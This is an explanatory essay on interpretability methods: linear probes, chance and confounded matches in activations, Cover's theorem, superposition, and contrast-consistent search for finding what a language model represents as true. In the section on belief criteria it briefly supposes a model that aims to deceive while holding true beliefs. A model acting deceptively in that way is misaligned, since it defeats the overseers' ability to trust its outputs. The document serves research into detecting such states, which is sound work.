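# Spurious correlations in neural activations, and how to tell which activations carry content

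## Activations, probes and what it means to carry content

A neural network computes its output through a long series of arithmetic steps, each of which produces numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, often try to match these numbers to properties of the input. For example, they may feed in many sentences and look for numbers that vary with whether the sentence is true or whether a film review is favourable. A match may mean that the network has learned to track the property, or it may be spurious, meaning that the number correlates with the property in the data but does not encode it. Large networks compute so many numbers that some spurious matches are to be expected, and no single test removes them all.

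### Layers, units and directions

A language model first cuts a text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two steps in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small ordinary neural network transforms the list at each position. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's list at the last position, so any information in the text that affects the prediction has to reach that list.

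An activation, or activation vector, is the list of numbers a network produces at one token after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so it produces 131,072 of these numbers per token. A unit is one coordinate of the vector. A direction is a weighted combination of units. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, an activation h gets the score s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆, which can be high or low like the value of a single unit. Researchers study directions because training doesn't force a network to represent a property in one unit.

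### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method, in which the original network stays fixed and a second model learns to predict some property from the network's activations, without access to the text itself.

For example, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, ran Llama on statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They recorded the activation at the closing full stop, where attention can bring in information from the whole sentence. They subtracted the average training activation, then fitted weights so that the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), came close to the labels. The fitted weights are that layer's "truth direction".

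A probe should be evaluated on held-out statements, which were not used to fit it. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose that three true statements score 2.1, 0.7 and −0.2, and two false ones score 0.3 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but puts them in the wrong order. On the simple city statements, Poulis and colleagues found almost perfect separation from layer 4 onwards.

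Most probes are linear, which means that they use a single direction in the activation space. A more flexible classifier might compute the property from other information in the activation, and its success would then reflect the classifier more than the network. Belinkov points out that even a linear probe's score depends on the choice of probe and the data used to fit it, as well as on the network.

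### Readable, learned, used

Almost perfect separation of true and false statements supports the claim that truth is *readable* from the activation, meaning that someone can decode it, at least on statements like those in the test. Researchers often also want to claim that truth is *learned*, meaning that training put the information there, or *used*, meaning that the network's output depends on it.

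A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if the network never learned it. Suppose every true statement in a set about French cities ends in "France" and every false one ends in "Australia". An untrained network with random weights still turns the two words into different vectors. This difference affects the activations at the full stop, so a probe can detect it there and do well on held-out statements of the same kind.

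A model may also learn to represent a property without using it in every task. For example, it might learn in training to mark at the full stop whether a statement is true, because texts sometimes go on to correct a falsehood. If a user then asks for a German translation of the sentence, the mark may have no effect on the answer, since the translation doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true. A probe can therefore predict a property that the model isn't using. In an experiment that Belinkov summarises, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so that it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations.

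To show that a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and observe the output. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They asked a model whether a statement was true, altered the activations along the supposed truth direction, and measured how the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" changed. From this and from probes, they concluded that language models, at sufficient scale, represent truth linearly. An effect on the output is not enough by itself, because altering a random network's activations also changes its output. The change has to match what we would expect if the model switched from treating the statement as true to treating it as false.

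### Where spurious matches come from

*Chance* is the simplest source of spurious correlations. With few statements and many thousands of units, some unit will separate the true ones from the false ones by luck, much as some coin among thousands will land heads ten times in a row. Testing on held-out data protects against this for a single probe, but much less well when a researcher tries every layer and unit on the same held-out data and reports the best result.

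More data of the same kind would remove chance matches but not *confounds*, which are other properties that vary with the target property in the data. Early truth probes by Azaria and Mitchell scored well on a dataset that contained "Paris is the capital of France" but no sentences with "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had received some training on other negations. Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on affirmative city statements at layers 4 to 10 and applied them to negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The AUROC was close to 0, meaning that the probes scored nearly all false statements above true ones. These early directions may track whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in affirmative statements but is its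 opposite in negated ones. A near-perfect score on affirmative statements at layer 4 was therefore no evidence of a truth direction. The result does not rule out such a direction elsewhere in the model, since the same kind of probe did carry over to negated statements in the middle layers.

Negation is an easy confound to remove. Others are harder to avoid because reliable labels require a test set of well-settled claims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that, for such claims, truth coincides with being easy to verify online and with being accepted by the scientific community. The model's recall process may be another confound. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. Some of a model's false answers produce activations that largely overlap with those of correct answers,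 and standard detectors miss them.

The remaining source is *information in the input* that even an untrained network passes on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reports a test in which probes on BERT, an older language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did clearly better than chance at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. This is probably because words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment, and random layers still represent different words differently.

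A second experiment in the same paper used place names from around the world and Pythia-160m, a small language model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Layers with random weights lowered the figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The embeddings were themselves trained, so some of the geographic information was learned. The comparison isolates the layers' contribution, which was much smaller than the raw score suggested.

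Punctuation can cause the same problem for truth probes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" with and without a closing full stop. With the full stop, both sentences end in the same token, so the embedding at that position cannot separate them. Without it, the last token is the answer itself, and the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 at the embeddings, slightly above chance before the network had computed anything.

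### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures of interpretability methods into four kinds, which apply to far more than probes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example with truth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result shifts with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or lacks a correction for the number of comparisons | One unit out of thousands separates twenty statements by luck |
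| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The researcher allows one direction, but no one direction separates true from false |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "True" and "city and country belong together" pick out the same sentences |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The measured quantity is not the one that the claim concerns | A high AUROC serves as proof that the network computes truth |

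Chance matches are estimation error, which ordinary statistics can deal with. Confounds are mainly a problem of non-identifiability. If the data contain no negations, collecting more data of the same kind will not reveal which of two properties a direction follows. Information from the input leads to a mismatch, because the probe's score accurately measures what can be read from the activations but is wrong as evidence of what the model has learned or uses.

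A statistically sound probe result can still fail to support the claim based on it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, probes on the model's own activations did no better than probes on other models' activations. The probes did predict correctness, but that doesn't support the idea that the model has private knowledge of its own reliability.

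A misspecified probe tends to miss content that the activations carry. Vicidomini used the main direction of difference between paired true and false sentences, without fitting a classifier. On a mix of two test sets, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.638, while an ordinary linear probe on the same activations reached 0.841. A low score may therefore mean that the method is too narrow.

The position paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems because better estimates do not fix it. The negation results support this view in the case of truth. However, the paper's own experiments use small models, and they show that probes can mislead in these ways but not how often this happens in the largest current systems.

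### When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning papers often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but do not represent it. The paper argues that to represent something, a state must also play a role in the system that is sensitive to what the state is about.

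Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the strict notion into three testable criteria. One of them, *Information*, requires only that the activations carry information about the property that can be read out, which a probe establishes by succeeding on unseen inputs. The probe's loss also gives a lower bound on the amount of information. If true and false statements are equally common, the uncertainty about a label is 1 bit, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about it. Harding argues that success on unseen inputs also excludes mere coincidence, a condition that comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Such success rules out chance correlations but not confounds, because the unseen inputs are usually constructed in the same way as the training set.

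Under Harding's criterion of *Use*, the network must use the information to perform its task. To test this, researchers make the activation less informative about the property, leave other information unchanged, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model favors "is" over "are" by 99 to 1 after "the man with the children". If erasing grammatical number makes the odds about even, that is evidence that the model uses this information. If the model switches to "was" with the same confidence, the intervention has disturbed something else.

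The *misrepresentation* criterion requires that an activation can be wrong about a particular input. To test for this, a researcher takes a case where the model fails, pushes the activation towards the correct label, and checks whether the output improves. The criterion presupposes that the model uses the activation, since an error that never affects the output could not explain a failure. Philosophers disagree about whether the criterion is needed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says it is natural to describe part of a small network as misrepresenting two inputs as the same, and that this may help explain a wrong answer. Yetman, in *Representation in large language models* (2025), omits the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The dispute matters little for experiments, because correcting an activation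 is a useful way to test whether the model uses it, whichever side is right.

Belief calls for more than the representation of a grammatical property, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for it, each a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they survive rephrasing and fit together logically, so that a high score for "Paris is in France" goes with a low one for its negation.
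- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- Use: the model relies on them in producing its output.

Accuracy, coherence and uniformity all concern what a probe can read from activations. They make the claim harder to satisfy by accident, and testing for coherence would have exposed the probes that failed on negation. They do not show that the model uses the information, and they cannot rule out some rival interpretations, because "most Westerners believe this" is roughly as coherent as "this is true". Use is also harder to test for belief than for grammar. A model that aims to deceive benefits from true beliefs as much as an honest one does, so the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing.

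None of these criteria directly tests whether training put the property into the activation. On Shea's account, internal states represent in the service of a task, and processes such as natural selection and learning explain why systems with such states arise. Harding instead takes the task as given, partly because language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, so it is unclear which task should count. A network with random weights can therefore satisfy Information, but it fails Use because it performs no task well enough for an intervention to make its performance worse.

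## How many activations match a property by chance, and how the number grows with model size

The best-known demonstration of chance matches comes from brain scanning. An fMRI scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and researchers test whether each voxel's signal changes with the task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a strong result less than once in a thousand tests (p < 0.001). Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

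At p < 0.001, noise should produce about eight false positives in 8,064 tests, and the salmon had twice as many. One reason may be that the researchers had blurred the images, as is usual, so neighbouring voxels shared noise and tended to pass the threshold together. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in *NeuroImage* corrected for the number of tests, but only 9 of 42 studies at one conference poster session did. Many researchers instead used a stricter fixed threshold, and kept it the same for 15,000 voxels as for 45,000, although the larger search would produce three times as many false positives.

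In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers gave BERT random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. They averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, then tested whether the layer's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the sentiment of the review. Several correlations were significant at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive a correction. A probe on the same random layers also did better than guessing, but this was probably due to information in the input, not chance.

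### Counting matches for single units

Suppose a researcher runs n labelled texts through a model, records one activation vector per layer for each text, and computes the correlation between each unit and the label. The correlation is the average product of the unit's activation and the label across the texts, after both are rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. If the unit is unrelated to the label, positive and negative products tend to cancel, and the correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.06 for 300 texts.

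A test at level α accepts a unit if noise would produce a correlation at least as strong with probability α or less. For α = 0.05 and n texts, the cut-off is about 1.96/√n, or 0.11 for 300 texts. Each unrelated unit passes with probability α, so m unrelated units produce mα false positives on average.

The strength of the best chance match grows much more slowly than the number of matches. The probability that a chance correlation exceeds x/√n in either direction falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so about m·e^(−x²/2) of m units will exceed it. This number drops to one at x = √(2 ln m), so the largest chance correlation is roughly √(2 ln m / n).

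That estimate is slightly too high. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derived the distribution of the largest correlation, R, between a response and many variables unrelated to it. For independent variables, their result implies that the most likely value of nR² is about 2 ln m − ln ln m − ln π.

BERT has 12 layers of 768 units, or 9,216 in all. Qwen3-14B, a larger open model from Alibaba, has 40 layers of 5,120 units, or 204,800. If the units were independent and unrelated to the label, a researcher could expect the following:

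| Texts | Units | False positives at 0.05 | Units with a correlation above 0.2 in size | Most likely largest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,216 | 461 | about 5 | 0.22 |
| 300 | 204,800 | 10,240 | about 100 | 0.26 |
| 3,000 | 9,216 | 461 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 3,000 | 204,800 | 10,240 | 0 | 0.08 |

The larger model has 22 times as many units and 22 times as many false positives, but its strongest match is only slightly stronger. If half the texts are positive, correlations of 0.22 and 0.26 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.63 and 0.65. A researcher who finds 10,000 units that "track truth" in the larger model and 500 in the smaller one has found roughly as many as chance would produce.

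Using more texts does not reduce the number of false positives, because the cut-off shrinks along with the noise, to 0.036 for 3,000 texts, but it does make the false positives weaker. A correlation of 0.2 in one of the larger model's units is unremarkable with 300 texts, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for it with 3,000. Reporting the strength of a match and the number of candidates searched is therefore more informative than reporting the number of significant units.

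The candidates can be directions in activation space as well as individual units. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The set held 32,768 directions for a single layer of a model with only 70 million parameters. If none of them were related to a property, about 1,640 would still pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level.

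### What correlated units change

Real units are not independent. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a unit often has similar values in neighbouring layers.

This does not change the average number of false positives, since each unrelated unit still passes 5% of the time, but it makes the number much less predictable. As an extreme case, suppose the 40 layers of Qwen3-14B were exact copies of one another, so that false positives came in blocks of 40. The average would still be 10,240, but the standard deviation would rise from about 100 to about 620. Finding 11,000 significant units would be very strong evidence of a real relationship if the units were independent, but little evidence if the layers were copies.

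Correlation between units also weakens the strongest chance match, because fewer units can match independently. With 40 identical layers, only 5,120 units would be distinct, and the most likely largest correlation over 300 texts would be 0.21 instead of 0.26. The effect is often small. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, half of which had correlations of 0.8 with one another, and found that this did not very strongly affect the distribution of the largest chance correlation. The formula for independent units is therefore a reasonable but cautious guide. Bennett and colleagues similarly warn that the simplest correction for many tests can be too strict for brain scans, where neighbouring voxels largely repeat one another.

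If ten neighbouring layers share most of their noise, a match that appears at all ten is closer to one confirmation than to ten.

### Combining units

Chance matches become much stronger when a researcher combines units. Let R be the correlation, across n texts, between an unrelated label and the best combination of s units chosen from m independent ones. Fan and colleagues show that, for small s, nR² behaves like the sum of the s largest squares among m random draws from a standard normal distribution. With 300 texts and 9,216 units, the best combination of five would have a correlation of about 0.47 with the label.

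Their main example uses 47,292 measurements of gene activity for each of 90 people. They used a standard selection method to predict the activity of one further gene. The method picked 25 measurements, and the fitted combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the gene's activity. With so many measurements and so few people, chance alone could produce a correlation this high. If the measurements were independent noise, choosing the best one at a time would reach 0.92 after about nine measurements.

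A linear probe uses all d units of a layer. If a researcher shuffles the labels and fits the probe to them by least squares, the expected R² is d/(n − 1), provided this is below one and no unit is an exact linear combination of the others. Correlations between the units don't change this average. With 768 units and 3,000 texts, R² is about 0.26, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. The best single unit in all of BERT would reach a correlation of only 0.07 on the same number of texts. With 5,120 units and 3,000 texts, the probe would normally fit the shuffled labels perfectly. The width of a layer therefore matters far more for probes than for single units.

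### Cover's theorem

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear boundary can fit perfectly. There are 2ⁿ ways to sort n points into two classes, and C(n, d) is the number of these that a flat boundary through the origin can separate in d dimensions. His theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning any d or fewer of their vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others).

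Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Start with n points and add one more. Some separable labellings of the old points have a separating boundary that passes exactly through the new point. Tilting this boundary very slightly puts the new point in either class, so each of these labellings gives rise to two. Every other separable labelling fixes the class of the new point and gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) labellings count twice. Hence:

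C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1)

A single point can go in either class, so C(1, d) = 2. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a sum of binomial coefficients:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

For four points in a plane, d is 3, because probes usually include a constant term, which lets the boundary miss the origin and acts as one extra dimension. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two it can't fit are those that give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

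When n is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ, so a linear boundary can fit every labelling. At n = 2d, it can fit exactly half of them. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines the capacity of a linear classifier as this halfway point, or two points per dimension. When n is much larger than 2d, a linear boundary can fit hardly any of the labellings.

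Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 reasoning tasks and recorded one vector of 5,120 numbers per task at each layer. To fit the labels exactly, a probe needs weights w such that w·hᵢ = yᵢ for every task i, where hᵢ is the task's vector at a given layer and yᵢ is its label, +1 or −1. If the 750 vectors are linearly independent, these are 750 independent equations in 5,120 unknowns, so they have solutions for any choice of labels, and the solutions fill a space of 4,370 dimensions. A researcher could therefore label the tasks by tossing a coin and still find a direction that sorts them without error. Researchers often penalise large weights, which may prevent the probe from reaching a perfect fit, but the direction still exists.

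The assumption of general position can fail. For example, if two texts produce the same activation, no probe can put them in different classes. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a structure with few dimensions, as real data tend to. They prove that the number of separable labellings then lies between C(n, s) and C(n, r), where r is the number of dimensions the vectors span and s is the largest number such that any s of the vectors are independent. If the 750 activations lay in general position within a flat space of 30 dimensions, the capacity would be 60 points, and a random labelling of all 750 would have almost no chance of being separable.

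A linear probe can still fit a property by chance when the activations have few intrinsic dimensions. A curve, for example, has one intrinsic dimension but can bend enough to span every dimension of the space around it. Sahoo and colleagues estimated between 21 and 34 intrinsic dimensions for their three groups of tasks, but the relevant number for a linear probe is how many dimensions the activations span, which may be far larger. A researcher can calculate that number from the recorded vectors before fitting a probe.

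### What held-out data repairs

When there are fewer texts than units, a perfect fit on the training texts is no evidence that the fit will hold on new ones. The label of a new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training data put it in one class and others put it in the other. By Cover's recursion, the share of separable labellings that leave a new point in general position ambiguous is C(n, d − 1)/C(n, d), where C(n, d) is the number of separable labellings of n points in d dimensions. For 750 points in 5,120 dimensions, both counts equal 2⁷⁵⁰, so the share is 100%. Even with 20,480 texts, or four per dimension, it would be about a third. Häberle and Bölcskei study this problem for structured data.

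Testing on held-out texts solves this problem. If the labels are coin tosses, a probe that fits the training set perfectly will still get about half of the held-out texts wrong. With 150 held-out texts, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is about 4 percentage points, so an accuracy of 65% is unlikely to be luck.

The protection is weaker if the researcher tries every layer. In Qwen3-14B, a probe can be fitted at 41 places, counting the embeddings and 40 layers. If all 41 probes performed at chance and their errors were independent, the best would typically score about 59% on 150 texts. Layers are correlated, so the real figure would be somewhat lower, but a researcher who reports the best layer still has to correct for the search. Selection also exaggerates genuine matches. Bennett and colleagues point out that when researchers pick voxels for their high correlation, they favour voxels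 whose correlation was raised by noise, so the reported correlation is too high. Likewise, the score of the best unit or layer will tend to fall on fresh data.

Testing on held-out data does not remove confounds. Sahoo and colleagues tested whether a model represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently, using 250 tasks of each type from three existing datasets. They divided the tasks into five parts and tested probes on each part after training them on the other four. At layer 32 the probes classified every task correctly, where guessing would give 33%. None of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels produced a comparable result (p < 0.0002).

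However, each type of reasoning came from its own dataset. The probes could have recognised the dataset from its vocabulary or number of answer options, and the held-out tasks contained the same clues. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the dataset, number of options and response length, accuracy fell to about 33.5%. They conclude that the perfect separation came entirely from format. The test can't support this conclusion, because dataset and reasoning type coincide in every example, so the removal also eliminated any real difference between the types of reasoning that a linear probe could detect.

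### Nearly orthogonal directions

A layer with d units can have at most d directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but far more if the angles only need to be close to 90 degrees.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular because of the same cancellation that keeps chance correlations small. The cosine of the angle between them is a sum of d products, one per unit. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so the cosine has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In 5,120 dimensions this is 0.014, which corresponds to an angle less than one degree from perpendicular.

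Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument to count how many directions fit in d dimensions when the cosine between any two must be at most μ in size. They construct m directions by setting each entry at random to +1/√d or −1/√d. For any one pair, the cosine exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is less than m²e^(−dμ²/2). This bound is below one whenever m is smaller than e^(dμ²/4), so a suitable set of m directions must exist in that case.

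Random choice guarantees that 5,120 dimensions can hold at least about 360,000 directions whose pairwise cosines all stay within ±0.1, or more than 10²² if the limit is ±0.2. In 768 dimensions, the guaranteed number for a limit of ±0.2 is only about 2,160. For a fixed limit, doubling the width of a layer squares the guaranteed number. A careful arrangement may fit more directions.

### How many features a layer can hold

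Researchers often assume that language models store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Garg and colleagues ask how many features a layer can hold if they are both stored and read linearly. In their model, each feature i has a strength zᵢ between −1 and 1 and a representation vector aᵢ, and the activation is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. Each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ, whose dot product with the activation must be within ε of zᵢ. At most k of the m features are active in any one text.

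Reading a feature this way also picks up a little of every other active feature. If all cosines are below μ, up to k active features can add an error of at most kμ, so setting μ to ε/k keeps the error below ε. Garg and colleagues use this to prove that a number of units proportional to k² log m is enough for m features. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of units.

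They also prove that a layer cannot use many fewer units than this. If a layer has too few units for its features, any sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair that interfere noticeably. At least 2k features therefore interfere with some other feature, and at least k of them shift its reading in the same direction. A text in which those k features are all active would produce an error larger than ε, so the number of units must be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(m/k). The same limit applies if features are either on or off and the probe only has to tell which, even if the probe also has a constant term and a standard activation function. More powerful nonlinear methods can recover the features from a number of units proportional to k log(m/k).

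The exponential growth depends heavily on how few features are active at once. With 5,120 units and an allowed error of 0.5, the construction guarantees room for about 485 million features if at most four are active. If ten can be active, it guarantees only about 25, far fewer than the 5,120 possible if each feature had its own unit. These guarantees cover even the worst combination of features. In a typical text, errors of opposite sign partly cancel, and with random directions the usual error is nearer to √(k/d) for k active features and d units, or 0.14 with 100 active features. Large-scale superposition is therefore plausible, though the theorem doesn't show how many features a trained model stores.

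Garg and colleagues count the features that a layer can hold at once and that remain readable in every allowed combination. Cover's theorem instead counts the ways of labelling one set of texts that a probe can fit, whether or not the model stores anything that corresponds to the labels. Even if a layer of 5,120 units stored no features, a probe could find a direction that perfectly fits any of the 2⁷⁵⁰ labellings of 750 texts, as long as the layer's activations were in general position.

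Superposition also creates spurious matches that can persist in large samples. A direction that mainly represents one feature also responds slightly to many others. If one of those other features varies strongly with the label in the test data, the direction will correlate with the label too, and testing more texts will make the correlation more statistically significant. A weak but highly significant match may therefore come from the direction's slight response to another feature.

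The direction that reads a feature can differ from the direction that represents it. A probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of *other* features, but those vectors can point in similar directions. Suppose that a layer with two units represents "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) then gives a reading of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while (0, 1) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Pushing the activation along the "cat" probe would raise the "cat" reading and lower the "happy" reading. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of features in which each probe vector is almost orthogonal to its own feature's representation vector. This cannot happen if the readings are accurate and all the vectors have lengths close to one, but a trained network need not meet both conditions.

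## Why many different directions can pass a test for truth

Testing a direction on enough new data rules out chance matches, but some spurious directions pass no matter how much data researchers use, because properties other than truth also satisfy the test. The best-studied case is a test of logical consistency, which researchers proposed as a way to identify what a language model represents as true without using labels.

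### Contrast-consistent search

A probe trained on labelled statements can learn the labellers' mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies only on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activation at the last token of each. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the words "Yes" and "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training looks for weights that minimise the following loss, averaged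 over all questions:

L = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could minimise this term alone by assigning 0.5 to every text. The second term, the confidence loss, penalises this because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The total loss is zero only when the probe assigns 1 to one text and 0 to the other.

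The probe answers "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. However, a probe that gets every question wrong can have the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the better result, which uses one bit of information from the test labels.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they did not favour one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on labels was right 83.7% of the time. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS, so CCS was not simply predicting the model's output.

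### Burns's conjecture and a counterexample

Truth may not be the only property that satisfies the loss. A model might also represent "what a human would say", which is about as consistent as truth. Burns conjectured that even a far more capable model would consistently represent only a few such "truth-like" features. For example, a model would rarely benefit from computing whether Bill Gates would agree with a statement, unless the prompt asked about him.

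If the conjecture is right, researchers could list all the candidates by repeating the search and then pick out the one that represents the model's beliefs. Picking one of 2ᵏ candidates takes k bits of information. Burns expected to need between one and three bits, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would be manageable. One bit might come from questions that no human can answer, where the feature for human opinion should give a probability near 0.5, while the feature for the model's own belief might give one near 0 or 1.

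One reader replied with a counterexample in which a layer has d units and stores one fact in each. A text that asserts fact i puts +1 in unit i and 0 everywhere else, and a text that denies it puts −1 there instead. Any direction whose weights are each +1 or −1 then gives every fact a score of +1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score. If we multiply the weights by a large constant, the probability of one statement in each pair approaches 1, the probability of the other approaches 0, and the loss approaches zero.

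There are 2ᵈ of these directions. With three facts there are eight. One classifies all three facts correctly, one gets all three wrong, and the other six get only some right. More texts about the same facts would not rule out any of these directions, because every text produces one of the same 2d activations. Subtracting the averages rules out only two of the directions if the "Yes" text always asserts the fact. The score for each fact then becomes its weight minus the average weight, which has the same sign as before unless all the weights are equal.

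The reader did not think real models store facts this way, but suggested that they might encode *groups* of facts, such as those that Democrats accept and Republicans reject. Truth would then be one combination of the groups, and many other combinations would be just as consistent. With a few hundred groups, the number of candidates would be 2 to the power of several hundred.

Another reader objected that a network cannot have exponentially many features, because it has to store them in its parameters. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly as d², and the best depth grows only with the logarithm of the width, so the number of features can grow no faster than about d² log d. The first reader answered that "feature" here meant only a direction with a low CCS loss, and a network doesn't have to compute or store each such direction separately. In the example, it stores d facts, and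 the 2ᵈ directions are different ways of adding them up.

Each side is right by its own definition. The parameter count limits how many different things a network can compute, but CCS searches over all directions, including ones the network never uses. The objector preferred to count independent dimensions, and the example has only d of them. But picking one of 2ᵈ directions still takes d bits, which is thousands for a typical layer, whereas Burns had hoped to need at most ten.

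### Roger's experiments

The counterexample is about an imaginary network. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Roger looked for multiple truth-like directions in two real models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a labelled probe reached at least 90% accuracy.

Some results favoured CCS. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as a separate probe for each one, so CCS had found something that the datasets share. Repeated runs on one dataset also found similar directions, with cosine similarities of around 0.4 or more, compared with about 0.016 for random directions in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions.

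Roger then tested untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Choosing whichever labelling of the probe's outputs as "true" and "false" scores higher explains only part of this. On 400 test questions, that choice would raise the score of a probe unrelated to the answers from 50% to about 52%. The random directions must therefore have been picking up real differences between true and false texts. Roger concluded that researchers should compare CCS with random probes rather than with 50%. Burns agreed, but doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate by a factor of five, from 25% to 5%.

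In another experiment, Roger ran CCS repeatedly and required each new direction to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. For the probe trained on all datasets in UnifiedQA, for example, it went from 92% in the first round to 91% in the second. Sums of these directions often worked well too. Each of the 20 directions can be included in a sum or left out, which gives about a million combinations, so choosing one takes 20 bits.

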